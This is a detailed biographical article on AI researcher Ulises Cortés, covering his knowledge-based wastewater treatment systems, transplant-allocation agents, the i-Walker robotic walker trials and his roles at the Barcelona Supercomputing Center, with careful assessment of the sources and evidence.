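# Ulises Cortés, artificial intelligence researcher in Barcelona

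## Education, university posts and honours

Ulises Cortés García (Mexico City, 1960) is a computer scientist who has spent nearly all of his career in Barcelona. He is professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), and since 2017 he has led AI research at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre. He first worked on programs that reason from stored expert knowledge, which he applied to wastewater treatment and medicine. He later moved to machine learning on very large computers and to advising public bodies on the ethics of AI. He still held both posts in June 2026, when he signed *Elogi dels mèrits del Dr. Joan Manuel del Pozo Álvarez*, a speech for another scholar's honorary doctorate, as professor of computer science at UPC and director of BSC's AI research area.

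Cortés began his career when researchers wrote a machine's knowledge by hand as rules, and he is still working now that machines extract most of it from data. Most published information about him comes from Cortés himself, his employers or institutions that have honoured him, and their short biographies differ on dates, counts and, in one case, the name of a prize.

### From Monterrey to Barcelona

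Cortés says he first encountered AI in 1980, through the programming language LISP, while he was a student at the Instituto Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. LISP dates from the late 1950s and represents nearly everything, including programs, as lists of symbols. This made it convenient for writing programs that manipulate statements and rules as well as numbers, and it was the usual language of AI research for decades.

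He received his engineering degree in 1982 and arrived at UPC that October. He defended his doctoral thesis there on 14 December 1984. Both years appear in two biographies titled *Ulises Cortés*, one from CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (2023), and one from Cercle d'Economia, a business forum in the same city (2024).

Cortés's supervisor was Ramon López de Mántaras, who had worked on AI since 1975, when very few people in Spain did, and who founded the AI research institute of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. The Galician association of computer engineers made López de Mántaras an honorary member as a pioneer of the field in Spain and Europe, according to CiTIUS, a research centre in Santiago de Compostela whose external scientific committee he chairs.

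The dates of Cortés's posts at UPC are where the biographies blur. There are three to keep apart:

- 1982, when he joined the university;
- 1988, when he got tenure;
- 2006, when he became full professor (*catedrático*), the highest rank in a Spanish university.

The Conversation's *Ulises Cortés*, an author profile on a site where academics write for the public, gives all three dates, but the sentence opens by calling him full professor and researcher "since 1982" and puts the other two dates in a parenthesis. A quick reader will date his full professorship 24 years too early. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *The UdG will award him the highest recognition* lists him as professor and researcher at UPC "since 2006", which omits more than two decades of his work there. Both problems are easy to explain, because English uses "professor" both for anyone who teaches at a university and for the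 top rank, and short biographies switch between the two senses.

### Knowledge-based systems and machine learning

Descriptions of his research refer to knowledge-based systems, which are programs that solve problems by applying rules of inference to stored expert knowledge. A medical system might hold hundreds of rules, such as one that says fever with a stiff neck is a reason to test for meningitis, and chain them together to reach a recommendation. Because people write the knowledge into the system, they can also read and correct it.

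Machine learning starts from examples instead. The programmer supplies a set of cases, such as past patients' records and diagnoses, and a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers fit them. Nobody writes the program's rules, and people often can't read them afterwards.

The Conversation lists Cortés's subjects as knowledge acquisition and concept formation in knowledge-based systems, machine learning, and autonomous intelligent agents (programs that pursue goals without step-by-step instructions). Knowledge acquisition means getting expertise from specialists, who often cannot put it into words, and turning it into a form that a program can use. In concept formation, a program sorts cases into categories that nobody defined for it beforehand. If a program can form useful categories from raw cases, specialists have less to explain.

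In 1998, Cortés and Karina Gibert, a colleague at UPC, published "Clustering based on rules and knowledge discovery in ill-structured domains", which uses rules to help guide clustering, a learning technique that automatically groups similar cases. Ill-structured domains have no complete theory, and experts have only partial knowledge of them, so neither rules nor data are enough by themselves.

Cortés says one of the questions that drove his research is how to know, and how to measure, what a machine knows. He started with knowledge-based systems, whose rules anyone can print out, but a list of a thousand rules does not show which situations they fail to cover or which rules contradict each other in a rare case. The question still applies to systems that have learned from examples, which may have no readable list at all, so that the only way to find out what they know is to test them.

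### The research group and university service

In 1988, the year he received tenure, Cortés founded the Knowledge Engineering and Machine Learning Group (KEMLg) at UPC. KEMLg's *Research* also dates the group's activity in AI from 1988. Internet-in-a-Box's *Knowledge Engineering and Machine Learning Group*, a 2023 copy of the Wikipedia article, dates the group's establishment to 1988 but its activity to 1986. Both could be true if the members worked together for two years before formally establishing the group.

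KEMLg focused on applications from the start. The group describes its purpose as using AI techniques to support or analyse complex real-world systems in healthcare, the environment, industry and what it calls social and internet-based systems. Its methods include case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution of a similar old one; Bayesian networks, which calculate how probable different causes are given some evidence; and ontologies, which formally describe the concepts in a field. Cortés was the group's contact for assistive technologies, meaning devices that help older or disabled people live on their own, and Miquel Sànchez-Marrè was the contact for decision support.

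The group was never large. The Wikipedia copy lists two postdoctoral researchers, eight doctoral students and 47 alumni, and Gibert was director by then. The Catalan government recognised it as a "consolidated research group" for 2005 to 2008 and again for 2009 to 2012. This recognition is modest evidence, but it is independent of Cortés and UPC.

Cortés coordinated UPC's doctoral programme in AI from 1991 to 2012 and was also vice-dean for international relations from 1993 to 1998. From 2012 to 2014 he was deputy vice-rector for European research. In May 2024, Cercle d'Economia described him as coordinator of UPC's master's programme in AI. The doctoral post was probably the most important, because for 21 years he ran the programme that trained UPC's AI researchers, including many he did not supervise.

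CCCB names Cortés as a founding member of the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence and, in October 2023, as a board member of both the Spanish association and the European one, EurAI. According to *WHAI2024 Proceedings* (2024), the idea of documenting the histories of AI in Europe grew out of informal conversations among researchers in HUMANE-AI, a joint research project, and Cortés was one of the four most active, along with Frank Dignum, Luc Steels and Virginia Dignum. EurAI's board then took up the idea.

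### Doctoral students

Sources credit Cortés with supervising 24 or 25 doctoral theses. The difference could come from the date of the list or from a thesis with two supervisors. Two of these theses won the European dissertation award in AI from EurAI, then called ECCAI. The prize is a certificate and 1,500 euros. The award is useful evidence because EurAI, rather than Cortés's own university, chose the winners.

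Javier Vázquez-Salceda won the first, according to EurAI's *2003 AI Dissertation Award*, and received it in August 2004 at the European AI conference in Valencia. His thesis, on norms and electronic institutions in multi-agent systems, sets out a framework called HARMONIA. A multi-agent system is a collection of programs that act independently and have to deal with one another, for example as buyers and sellers. Electronic institutions regulate these dealings, as human institutions do in society.

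Real regulations are abstract. A rule may require a seller to treat customers "fairly", but no program can act on that until somebody has decided which steps are compulsory, which are forbidden and what order they come in. In his abstract, Vázquez-Salceda says the main concern of the thesis is how to define a formal relation between the abstract norms in an institution's regulations and the concrete rules and procedures of an electronic organisation that works under them. A designer could use this relation to trace a procedure back to the norm that justifies it. The entry *Javier Vazquez-Salceda* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, confirms that Cortés was the adviser and UPC the university. Vázquez-Salceda later published with Virginia and Frank Dignum, two of the people with whom Cortés later started the history project.

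The second award, for 2010, is harder to connect to Cortés. EurAI's *2010 AI Dissertation Award* went to Cristina Urdiales for *Cognitive assistance for persons with disabilities*, and EurAI lists her under the University of Málaga, with no mention of UPC or Cortés. A copy of a Wikipedia article hosted by Internet-in-a-Box lists the award among KEMLg's, names Cortés as her adviser and gives the thesis a different title, *CARMEN (Collaborative Autonomous Robot for Mobility ENhancement)*. On its own, this copy would be weak evidence for the claim.

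Two other documents make it credible. KEMLg's *News* reported in June 2011 that ECCAI had given its award to a former doctoral student of UPC's AI programme, a description that fits only Urdiales that year. The author notes to a paper by Cortés, Barrué and colleagues (2010), in *Assistive technologies for the new generation of senior citizens*, co-written by Urdiales, show that she already had a doctorate from Málaga and lectured there. Most likely, she wrote a second thesis at UPC while working in Málaga, and EurAI listed her employer. The Wikipedia copy is still the only source that names Cortés as the adviser, though the joint paper shows that the two worked together on the subject.

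That subject was shared control of a robotic wheelchair. Some people who cannot walk also cannot steer a powered chair safely, for instance after a stroke. A chair that drives itself would solve the safety problem but give the user no control. Under shared control, the person and the computer both steer, and the aim is to give only as much help as the person needs at that moment because, as Cortés and colleagues write in their paper, too much help may be as undesirable as too little. The thesis also won a prize from the Vodafone Spain Foundation in 2012 for work on accessibility and personal autonomy.

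The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists four doctorates supervised by Cortés's former student Vázquez-Salceda, all at UPC between 2011 and 2016. Vicenç Torra, an earlier student whom Cortés supervised jointly with Claudi Alsina, has six doctoral students and 17 academic descendants in total, according to the project's page *Vicenc Torra*. Ten of those descendants come through Aida Valls, who took her doctorate at UPC in 2002. These are minimum figures because the database relies on submissions.

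### Counting the publications

The figures for his publications differ more than those for the theses, mainly because the sources count different things. CCCB credits him with more than 70 articles in international journals. Barcelona Supercomputing Center credits him with 70 articles in indexed journals, 5 books and more than 150 conference contributions, from over 50 research projects, half of them with international funding. Neither source provides a list of the publications that an outsider could check.

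Rankless' *Ulises Cortés*, which draws on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists 125 papers with about 1,700 citations. That count is well above 70 and well below the 220 or so that the articles and conference contributions would total, roughly as one would expect from a database that covers journals better than conferences. Automatic databases also mix up authors and miss older work, so the figure is only a rough check.

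Of the 125 papers, 58 are classified under artificial intelligence, 19 under computer vision and pattern recognition, and 10 under water science and technology, although wastewater is the application Cortés is best known for. Some of the wastewater papers are probably counted under artificial intelligence, since he also published on the subject in AI journals. The most frequent topics are logic and reasoning (19 papers), multi-agent systems (17) and the semantic web (17), an attempt to give web data a meaning that programs can process.

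### Honours

In 1998 and 1999 Cortés held the CLUSTER chair at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. CLUSTER is a network of European technical universities. The chair was more an academic appointment than a prize, and it reflected his general standing among those universities. He took it up just as he finished five years as vice-dean for international relations.

One of his two honours from Mexico is level III in the national researcher system, the highest of its three numbered levels. The country's science council awards it for sustained research and for training other researchers. It is the most purely academic of his honours because it depends on a review of his output.

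Cortés's curriculum vitae lists his other Mexican honour as "Mexican of the year" for 2018. But *Ulises Cortés named “Mexicano Distinguido 2018”* (2018), a notice from UPC's informatics faculty (FIB), describes him as one of 31 people whom the Mexican government recognised as distinguished Mexicans living abroad. He was chosen for his career in AI research, and specifically as head of a BSC research group.

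The government's description supports the faculty. According to Consulado de México en Kansas City's *Reconocimiento “Mexicanos Distinguidos” en Kansas City a investigador y biólogo Jorge Soberón* (2018), a press release about another winner, Mexico created the award that year for citizens abroad who had made extraordinary contributions in their fields and promoted a positive image of the country. The 31 winners lived in 31 cities across 16 countries, so the government seems to have picked one person per city. Each received a diploma and a silver medal. The award is a real distinction, but it is incorrect to call it "Mexican of the year".

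Cortés also received a smaller prize, the "Premio ESTYLF 2012", for 25 years of work in fuzzy logic, according to Internet-in-a-Box. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to a degree, rather than only true or false, so a program can reason with "the water is rather cloudy" without a sharp line between cloudy and clear.

Cortés's highest academic honour is an honorary doctorate from the Universitat de Girona. The university's leadership proposed him, and the management committee of its doctoral school voted on the proposal on 12 April 2023. Eleven of the committee's 16 members attended and all supported it, according to the university's *Aprovació de la concessió del títol de Doctor Honoris Causa* (2023). The ceremony took place on 14 December 2023, 39 years to the day after he defended his thesis.

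University of Girona's *Dr. Ulises Cortés* gives the university's reasons for honouring him. It credits him with contributing to AI "from critical and humanist thought" and calls him a global authority on systems that help people make environmental decisions. It also cites his conviction that any adoption of AI must start from open, democratic, inclusive and secure solutions.

Research groups at the University of Girona had worked closely with Cortés on environmental systems, and Albert Sabater, who sponsored him for the degree, directs the Catalan observatory of AI ethics that Cortés has advised since 2020. The people who proposed him knew the work at first hand, which gives their opinion some weight, but they were also praising projects in which their own university had a share. The citation implies that the environmental systems performed well, which would need to be checked in the technical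 papers and with the treatment plants.

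## Artificial intelligence for wastewater plants and medicine

Around 1990 Cortés began working with Manel Poch, the founder of LEQUIA, the chemical and environmental engineering laboratory at the Universitat de Girona. They wanted to use AI to supervise wastewater treatment plants, where living organisms do much of the cleaning and ordinary automatic control often fails. Cortés also applied methods from this work, especially software agents, to medicine.

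### How a treatment plant works and why it goes wrong

In a typical plant, screens and settling tanks first remove the larger solids. The water then flows into an aerated tank, where bacteria and other microorganisms feed on the dissolved organic matter and stick together in clumps called flocs. Engineers call this mixture activated sludge. In a second settling tank, the clarifier, the flocs sink and the cleaned water runs off the top. Operators pump part of the settled sludge back into the aerated tank to maintain the microbial population and discard the rest.

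A conventional controller can do some of this well. For instance, it measures the oxygen dissolved in the tank and adjusts the air supply to hold it at a chosen level, the set point. But a storm or a factory spill can change the incoming wastewater within hours, and the mix of microorganisms shifts too. If thread-like (filamentous) bacteria take over, the sludge stops settling properly and may escape with the treated water. Adjusting the air supply may not fix this problem, which is known as bulking.

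A sensor can detect cloudy water leaving the plant, but it can't show whether the cause is an overloaded clarifier or badly formed flocs (Comas, Rodríguez-Roda and colleagues, 2003, *A knowledge-based approach to the deflocculation problem*). To find the cause, an expert needs laboratory results, which can take days, and a microscope examination. Cortés and Poch needed software that could combine sensor readings with this slower, less numerical information.

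### Learning from 527 days at Manresa

Their early work centred on a plant at Manresa, near Barcelona, that received about 30,000 cubic metres of water a day from 75,000 inhabitants. In *DAI-DEPUR* (1996), Sànchez, Cortés and colleagues describe using a program called LINNEO+ to sort 527 days of the plant's records from 1990 and 1991. Each day's record had 29 measurements from different points in the plant and 9 calculated figures for how well the treatment had performed.

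LINNEO+ is a classifier based on clustering, so it needs no labelled examples, and a day of plant operation can belong to a group to varying degrees. Experts then accept or reject the groups and interpret them. A second program, GAR, turns accepted groups into rules. One rule identifies days when heavily polluted water arrives, much of the pollution remains after the first settling tank, and the plant as a whole removes less than 93% of it. The experts interpret this as an overloaded plant with poor settling in the first tank.

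This partly solved the problem of getting knowledge out of specialists, because they only had to judge groups the program had found. The team also put the data in a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, where other researchers could try their methods on it.

DAI-DEPUR used this knowledge in a design for supervising the whole plant. Seven software agents monitored parts of the water line, such as the clarifier, and four more were to monitor the sludge line. A supervisory agent combined their reports. For example, if the clarifier agent detected a slight rise in the sludge level, with clear water above it and fewer microorganisms in the returning sludge, it would report suspected bulking. The supervisor would then request information on settling tests and microscope observations from the aerated tank's agent before making a diagnosis.

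If low oxygen then looked like the cause, the rules required the operator to check the oxygen sensor first. The operator would raise the set point if the sensor worked and recalibrate the sensor if it didn't. A conventional controller would act on the reading in both cases.

In 1996 much of this was still a plan. The team was restructuring the water-line agents and developing those for the sludge line. It had tested individual parts against expert opinion and plant data but had not finished testing the complete system. It also planned a pilot plant for trying out dangerous situations.

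### Reasoning from past cases

Rules work for problems that experts have foreseen. For other problems, DAI-DEPUR had a library of past situations at the plant, each with the action taken and its result. This method, called case-based reasoning, repeats four steps: retrieve the most similar case, adapt its solution, apply it and store the outcome. In *Learning and adaptation in wastewater treatment plants through case-based reasoning*, Sànchez-Marrè, Cortés and colleagues describe a library that starts with a few cases and grows as the plant operates.

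Everything depends on what "most similar" means. Sànchez and colleagues measured the distance between two cases, $C_i$ and $C_j$, as a weighted average of their differences:

$$d(C_i,C_j)=\frac{\sum_k e^{w_k}\,d(A_{ki},A_{kj})}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

Here $A_{ki}$ is the value of attribute $k$ in case $i$, and $w_k$ is the importance of that attribute. For a categorical attribute, such as the dominant organism, the difference is 0 if the two cases match and 1 if they don't. Because of the exponential, adding one to an attribute's weight multiplies its influence by about 2.7.

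The team later built a case library for a larger plant at Granollers, north of Barcelona, starting with 74 cases from the plant's records. The entry for 29 November 1999 is an example of the cycle. The plant was still removing pollution well that day, with chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution, falling about 92%, from 727 in the inflow to 61 in the outflow. But there was foam on the settling test, and the main filamentous organism under the microscope was *Microthrix parvicella*.

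The entry records a similarity of 94.1% between the retrieved case and the new one. With a match this close, the program normally only adjusts the numbers in the old plan, by simple interpolation. The diagnosis was foaming caused by *Microthrix*, which had too little food for the amount of sludge in the tank. The plan was for operators to remove the foam physically, discard more sludge, return less of it from the clarifier, and watch for *Nocardia*, another organism that causes foam.

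The plant's entry records a success because *Nocardia* began to decline within five days. That's an odd measure, since the diagnosis was that *Microthrix* caused the foam, and the entry has no later count for it. One case also can't show whether the foam would have cleared up anyway. This matters more than in an ordinary logbook because the program will recommend a stored success again. The library gained more than 100 cases in the first five months of field testing.

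### The trial at Granollers

From 1998 the partners worked on environmental decision support systems, which combine data, models and expert knowledge to help people choose an action. The Granollers system, which was of this kind, ran expert rules and case-based reasoning side by side, compared their conclusions and proposed a plan. Operators could try the options in a simulation of the plant, and they made the final decision.

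The plant treated sewage and industrial waste equivalent to the sewage of about 130,000 people, which made it a serious test for the time. According to Comas and colleagues, earlier knowledge-based systems for treatment plants had never really succeeded, and their developers had tested them on simulations, simplified cases or pilot plants.

Comas and colleagues, who included Cortés, Poch and two staff members of the Besòs river basin consortium, focused on deflocculation, in which flocs stay very small or don't form at all. They built a decision tree from the technical literature, interviews with experts and 334 consecutive days of plant data. The system began supporting operators in September 1999. During a four-month trial, operators found 123 problems, including nine cases of deflocculation, eight of which the system diagnosed correctly.

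It also raised two false alarms. Comas and colleagues report these as 2 out of 112 other cases, but 123 minus 9 is 114, so they may have meant that the system got the other 112 right. Either way, about eight in ten of its deflocculation diagnoses were correct, which is accurate enough to help an operator who can check them.

The 89% accuracy figure is very uncertain because it comes from only nine cases. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. The team also corrected and extended the rules during testing, so the system was still changing while it was being evaluated. The operators' own diagnoses were the standard, so a problem that both they and the system missed would not count as an error.

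The team's accounts of the trial don't quite agree. Elsewhere, the team has said that the 123 problems occurred over more than ten months and that the system identified all of them. The 2003 version is more believable because it separates what the operators found from what the system diagnosed, and reports a miss.

By January 2001 the system had detected 17 cases of deflocculation. It caught about 70% on the day the problem became noticeable and the rest while the problem was still developing. Early warning is probably the most valuable result, since damaged microorganism populations can take a long time to recover. But Comas and colleagues don't say how many cases the system missed over this longer period. Their results also cover only diagnosis. To show that the plant discharged cleaner water or cost less to run, they would have needed to compare it with similar periods or plants without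 the system.

Comas and colleagues acknowledged that users still found it hard to change the rules and that most of the knowledge remained general and static. They advised against using such a system as a plant's only supervisor.

### Other plants and whole rivers

A supervisory system built for the Granollers plant must be adapted before it is much use elsewhere. *Supervisory systems in waste water treatment plants*, a UdG thesis about moving the Granollers system to the nearby Montornès plant, describes these systems as very expensive to design, develop and apply, and proposes a standard procedure for reusing the knowledge. Cortés, Comas and colleagues set up a separate case library for the Girona plant and gave two examples of its responses in *Development of a Case-Based System for the Supervision of an Activated Sludge*.

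Ontologies offered another way to reuse knowledge. An ontology for wastewater might record that *Microthrix parvicella* is a filamentous bacterium and that filamentous bacteria can cause foaming. A program could then apply a general rule about filamentous bacteria to a microscope report that lists only *Microthrix*. Without that classification, somebody would have to write a separate rule for every organism.

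OntoWEDSS (2001) added a wastewater ontology to the existing rules and cases. In *OntoWEDSS*, Ceccaroni, Cortés and Sànchez-Marrè say this made the system more flexible. They built it around one case study but argue that its architecture would suit any wastewater plant. That's plausible for the vocabulary, since bacteria and clarifiers are much the same everywhere. But the warning levels and the actions that work still depend on the plant, and at Granollers these had come from local records and staff.

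A spin-off company, SISLTECH, followed in 2003. The cost of adapting the software is a central problem for a company, which can't afford to repeat years of research for each customer.

From 2008 the partners also used software agents to manage discharges across a river basin, whereas the agents in DAI-DEPUR had all served one plant. Factories and treatment plants along a river make separate decisions, and a discharge that a plant can handle on a dry day may overload it during a storm. So the agents have to coordinate parties with different interests as well as diagnose technical faults.

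Other researchers continued the work on cases. In *Demonstration of a tool for automatic learning and reuse of knowledge* (2006), Comas, Poch and researchers from Lund University in Sweden studied how plants could reuse experience from past incidents. In *Interoperating data-driven and model-driven techniques for the automated development* (2021), Pascual-Pañach, Cugueró-Escofet and Sànchez-Marrè again combined cases with rules, this time without Cortés.

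The Barcelona Supercomputing Center credits Cortés with designing and implementing a tool "with real application", and the trial at the Granollers plant supports that. His worldwide standing in the field is harder to judge from such trials, because his own collaborators ran them at plants in Catalonia.

### Software agents for organ transplants

In a 2023 speech, Cortés listed psychiatry, organ and tissue transplants, assistive technology and pain research among his medical subjects. The transplant work produced Carrel, a system of software agents for handling donated tissues and, later, organs. Carrel was an electronic institution of the kind Vázquez-Salceda studied in his thesis.

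Carrel's tasks were to select possible recipients from waiting lists and patient records, allocate the organ or tissue, and make sure the process followed the law. Because the agents handled medical data, the rules on what each one could do were especially important. *Formalizing an electronic institution for the distribution of human tissues*, which Cortés wrote with Vázquez-Salceda, Padget and others, singles out privacy, security and trust, including which agents may see patient records.

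To extend the system to organs, Vázquez-Salceda, Cortés and colleagues wrote a formal specification in ISLANDER, a language for describing electronic institutions (*The organ allocation process*, 2003). Such a specification lets designers examine the permitted steps before anyone relies on the software. The team also proposed a first way to link Carrel platforms in different places.

A later extension dealt with organs that doctors might discard. In *Extending CARREL's Architecture for Agents to Argue over the Viability*, Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues proposed that agents should exchange reasons for and against using an organ, because an organ that is unsuitable for most patients may be acceptable for one. For example, if a donor had an infection, one agent could argue that it rules out a transplant, and another could reply that a particular recipient can take an effective treatment for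 it.

Tolchinsky and colleagues believed that this could increase the supply of organs. That is a reasonable hope, but it concerns a design, not a tested system. A convincing test would run the system on past organ offers and ask independent transplant doctors whether each organ it classed as usable was safe, because the number of extra organs would mean little without that check.

### The i-Walker

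The evidence for the i-Walker, a robotic walker, is much stronger, because researchers tested it in two randomised trials. It came out of SHARE-it, an EU-funded project on technology to help older and disabled people live independently. Annicchiarico, Barrué and colleagues, including Cortés, originally intended it for older people with problems such as poor vision, tremor, muscle stiffness or cognitive impairment.

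The i-Walker looks like an ordinary four-wheeled walker, but it has motors in the rear wheels and sensors that measure tilt, movement and the force on each handle. After a stroke, many people are weaker on one side and push unevenly. The i-Walker measures the difference and gives more help to the weaker side. It can also help on slopes. The motors assist only when the person pushes, and a therapist can reduce the help as the patient improves.

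UPC built the prototypes. The SHARE-it team tried its devices with patients in real settings and ran experiments in the Casa Agevole, a house full of sensors, according to *Helping the elderly regain autonomy*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. CORDIS calls the results positive, but the EU funded the project, so the trials are better evidence than the Commission's own assessment.

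In the first, *Overground walking training with the i-Walker, a robotic servo-assistive device, enhances balance* (2016), Morone, Annicchiarico and colleagues randomly assigned 44 patients at the Santa Lucia Foundation in Rome to two groups. All the patients had suffered a first stroke less than 90 days earlier and could walk with some help. Both groups had two 40-minute therapy sessions a day, five days a week, for four weeks. In one of the daily sessions, the first group trained with the i-Walker while the second did conventional walking exercises. One patient dropped out of each group, leaving 21 in each.

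| Result | i-Walker | Conventional training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average reduction in time to walk 10 metres | 44.8% | 17.7% |
| Average increase in distance walked in 6 minutes | 109.2% | 32.6% |
| Patients with a clinically important gain in speed | 13 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Patients who fell in the next 6 months | 4 | 9 |

The gains in walking are large, and the assessor didn't know which training each patient had received, but individual results varied a great deal. The standard deviation for the increase in six-minute distance was 121.6 percentage points, larger than the average increase, so a few patients probably made very large gains. Morone and colleagues also found that balance improved more with the i-Walker as a share of each patient's possible improvement, but the groups' raw balance scores after training did not differ significantly.

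Morone and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the walker reduced falls, but the difference between four and nine people was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Patients reported their own falls, and nobody measured their walking or balance again after six months. The team registered the trial only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't check whether it had chosen its main measures in advance. ANZCTR, the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, lists SHARE-it itself as one of the two funders.

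Cortés also co-authored a paper on a much larger trial, which had less encouraging results. *Reducing Fall Risk with Combined Motor and Cognitive Training in Elderly Fallers* (Barban, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from 481 people in Italy, Greece, Spain and Serbia who were aged 65 or over and at risk of falling. Participants had 24 one-hour sessions of balance and walking exercises with the i-Walker, mental exercises on a touchscreen, a mixture of the two, or simple data entry as a control.

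The i-Walker exercises slightly reduced fear of falling, but only in the period just after training. The effect was largest in the mixed group, where the average score fell from 32 to 29.7 on a scale from 16 to 64. Balance and walking improved in all four groups. People who had used the walker did not improve significantly more than the others, including those who had spent their sessions typing names and addresses into a computer.

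The two trials don't necessarily contradict each other. The i-Walker's special feature is compensating for weakness on one side of the body, which is common after a stroke but not in older people generally. It may therefore be useful for stroke rehabilitation but not for preventing falls among older people in general. In the larger trial, even the small effect on fear may have come from the balance and walking exercises alone, since no group did the same exercises without the i-Walker.

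## Leading artificial intelligence research at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

The wastewater systems and the i-Walker needed little computing power by today's standards. At BSC, Cortés's group has had access to one of Europe's most powerful computers. The group has used the centre's machines to adapt language models to medicine, and it studied how people moved around Spain during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cortés has held several posts at the centre, with titles that are easy to confuse with those of newer colleagues.

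### The centre and its computer

UPC owns BSC jointly with the Spanish and Catalan governments. The two institutions share staff, including Cortés, and have buildings on the same street in Barcelona. BSC develops and manages information technology for scientific research. It also hosts equipment for EuroHPC, a European partnership that invests in supercomputers, according to *AI Institute Director*, a BSC job advertisement that closed in January 2025.

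The center's current supercomputer, MareNostrum 5, has a section suited to AI, with 1,120 nodes (individual computers) that each contain four Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). Training a language model consists mostly of multiplications, and these 4,480 GPUs can do huge numbers of them at once.

Each GPU has 64 gigabytes of memory. A model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 144 gigabytes at the usual precision, and training it needs several times more. Researchers therefore have to split a model this size across many GPUs, which few university departments can afford.

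In October 2026 BSC launched a programme that offers 100 start-ups 14 weeks of mentoring and access to the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer, as reported in Catalan News' *Barcelona Supercomputing Center launches AI accelerator for 100 startups* (2026).

### Cortés's posts and the new AI institute

According to the usual account of his career, Cortés was BSC's academic coordinator from 2007 to 2012 and became scientific head of its High Performance Artificial Intelligence group (HPAI) in 2017. The 2017 date is consistent with the notice of his 2018 Mexican award, which described him as head of a BSC research group.

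He later also took on relations with Latin America. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's staff page for *High Performance Artificial Intelligence* (HPAI) lists him as team leader, with a single title covering both jobs, and places the group in the Computer Sciences department. The group's visitors include Javier Béjar and Mario Martín, and Sergio Álvarez-Napagao is an associated researcher. In 2014, Béjar and Álvarez-Napagao had already published with Dario Garcia-Gasulla, later the lead researcher on HPAI's medical models, and with Cortés's former student Vázquez-Salceda. HPAI therefore partly continued an existing collaboration.

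In June 2026 Cortés had a grander title, director of BSC's AI research area, according to Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Joan Manuel del Pozo Álvarez, doctor honoris causa* (2026), the booklet that contains his speech for del Pozo. But two other people had similar titles by then or soon afterwards, because the centre had reorganised its AI work.

BSC created an AI Institute in 2025 and appointed Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a specialist in responsible AI and data science, as its first director that May (Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025)). In June it named Cristian Canton, formerly head of responsible AI at Meta, as associate director of BSC (Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025)). Canton described the institute as a common base for AI in life sciences, earth sciences,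 computer science and engineering, according to Ara's *The BSC creates a specialized institute to transfer and aggregate AI advances*.

Baeza-Yates left after about three months. BSC attributed this to "unfulfilled mutual expectations" in a statement that AIwire published as *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025). By September 2026 the director was Diego Perino, whom Europa Press interviewed under that title in *Diego Perino (Barcelona Supercomputing Center)* (2026). The same week, del Castillo's *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (2026) described Canton as the person responsible for AI research at the centre.

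Most likely, Canton oversees AI for the whole centre, Perino runs the institute that serves its four scientific areas, and Cortés leads HPAI within one of them. The job advertisement partly supports this, since it placed the institute's director directly under the executive board of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). But the titles don't show whether HPAI now belongs to the institute, or whether Cortés's "research area" is anything more than HPAI. Biographies that say he leads AI research at BSC are most safely read as meaning that he leads HPAI, because other departments have long had their own AI projects.

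### Tracking movement during the pandemic

BSC took part in 19 projects on COVID-19, ranging from searching for drugs to predicting how patients would fare in intensive care. Most were not HPAI's. *The ethical use of high-performance computing and artificial intelligence* (Cortés, Cortés and colleagues, 2021) describes several of these projects but concentrates on the Global Data Science Project, in which HPAI had a leading part.

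This project brought together about 40 people from eight countries to study the effects of the virus and of social distancing in New York, Tokyo and Barcelona. HPAI led the Barcelona case, according to a BSC press release republished by Science|Business, *BSC uses bioinformatics, AI and supercomputer in the fight against the coronavirus*.

The group wanted to know whether data from people's phones could show how well a lockdown was working. Facebook and Google had released such data, stripped of names and averaged over areas. Facebook's figure was the percentage of people who spent a whole day within one square of about 500 by 500 metres. Google's measured how much more time people spent at home than they had in January and early February 2020. If both were good measures of confinement, they should rise and fall together.

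During the lockdown, both showed that Spaniards cut their movements sharply within about 48 hours in mid-March 2020 and kept them very low for seven weeks. For two of those weeks the government also closed non-essential workplaces, which increased the number of people who stayed put by 10 to 15%.

It is unclear whether the closures slowed the virus. Detected cases kept falling at about the same rate after the workplaces reopened, but, as Cortés and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe what would have happened without the closures. They also suggest that the strict phase may have made people more willing to stay at home afterwards, which is plausible but can't be tested with the phone data.

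The two measures diverged in the summer. By the end of August, people were spending a normal amount of time at home at weekends, but in several regions they were still spending 5 to 15% more than normal on working days. By combining two harmless-looking datasets, the group found a change in people's habits that neither company had set out to publish. Cortés and his colleagues treat this as an ethical problem as well as a result, because a government or a company could use the same method to test which messages change people's behaviour.

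They describe several safeguards:

- They used only anonymised averages, and combined Facebook's more local figures into regional ones.
- They checked with Facebook that its areas were large enough to prevent anyone from tracing individuals, especially where few people live.
- They warned against comparing regions without context. A villager may drive a long way to a shop and meet hardly anyone, so a rule based on distance alone could isolate rural areas for no good reason.
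- They noted that phone data underrepresents the oldest and youngest people.

They also argue that citizens should be told why an authority collects such data, who can see it and when it will be deleted, and that civil society groups should help oversee its use.

The paper is less convincing on the risk of identifying people. It warns that someone who appears in several datasets could become recognisable when the datasets are combined, but its authors later say they are "sure" that this could not happen with theirs. They never had the raw data, so they depended on what the companies told them. They were very probably right about averages over whole Spanish regions, most of which have more than a million inhabitants, but the same confidence would be misplaced for averages over a village.

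A more basic fault is in the declaration of interests, which discloses that an author belongs to a research group with an unpaid partnership with Facebook's data programme, but has "XX" in the published text where the name should be. This looks like a placeholder that nobody replaced, which is unfortunate in a paper that calls for transparency.

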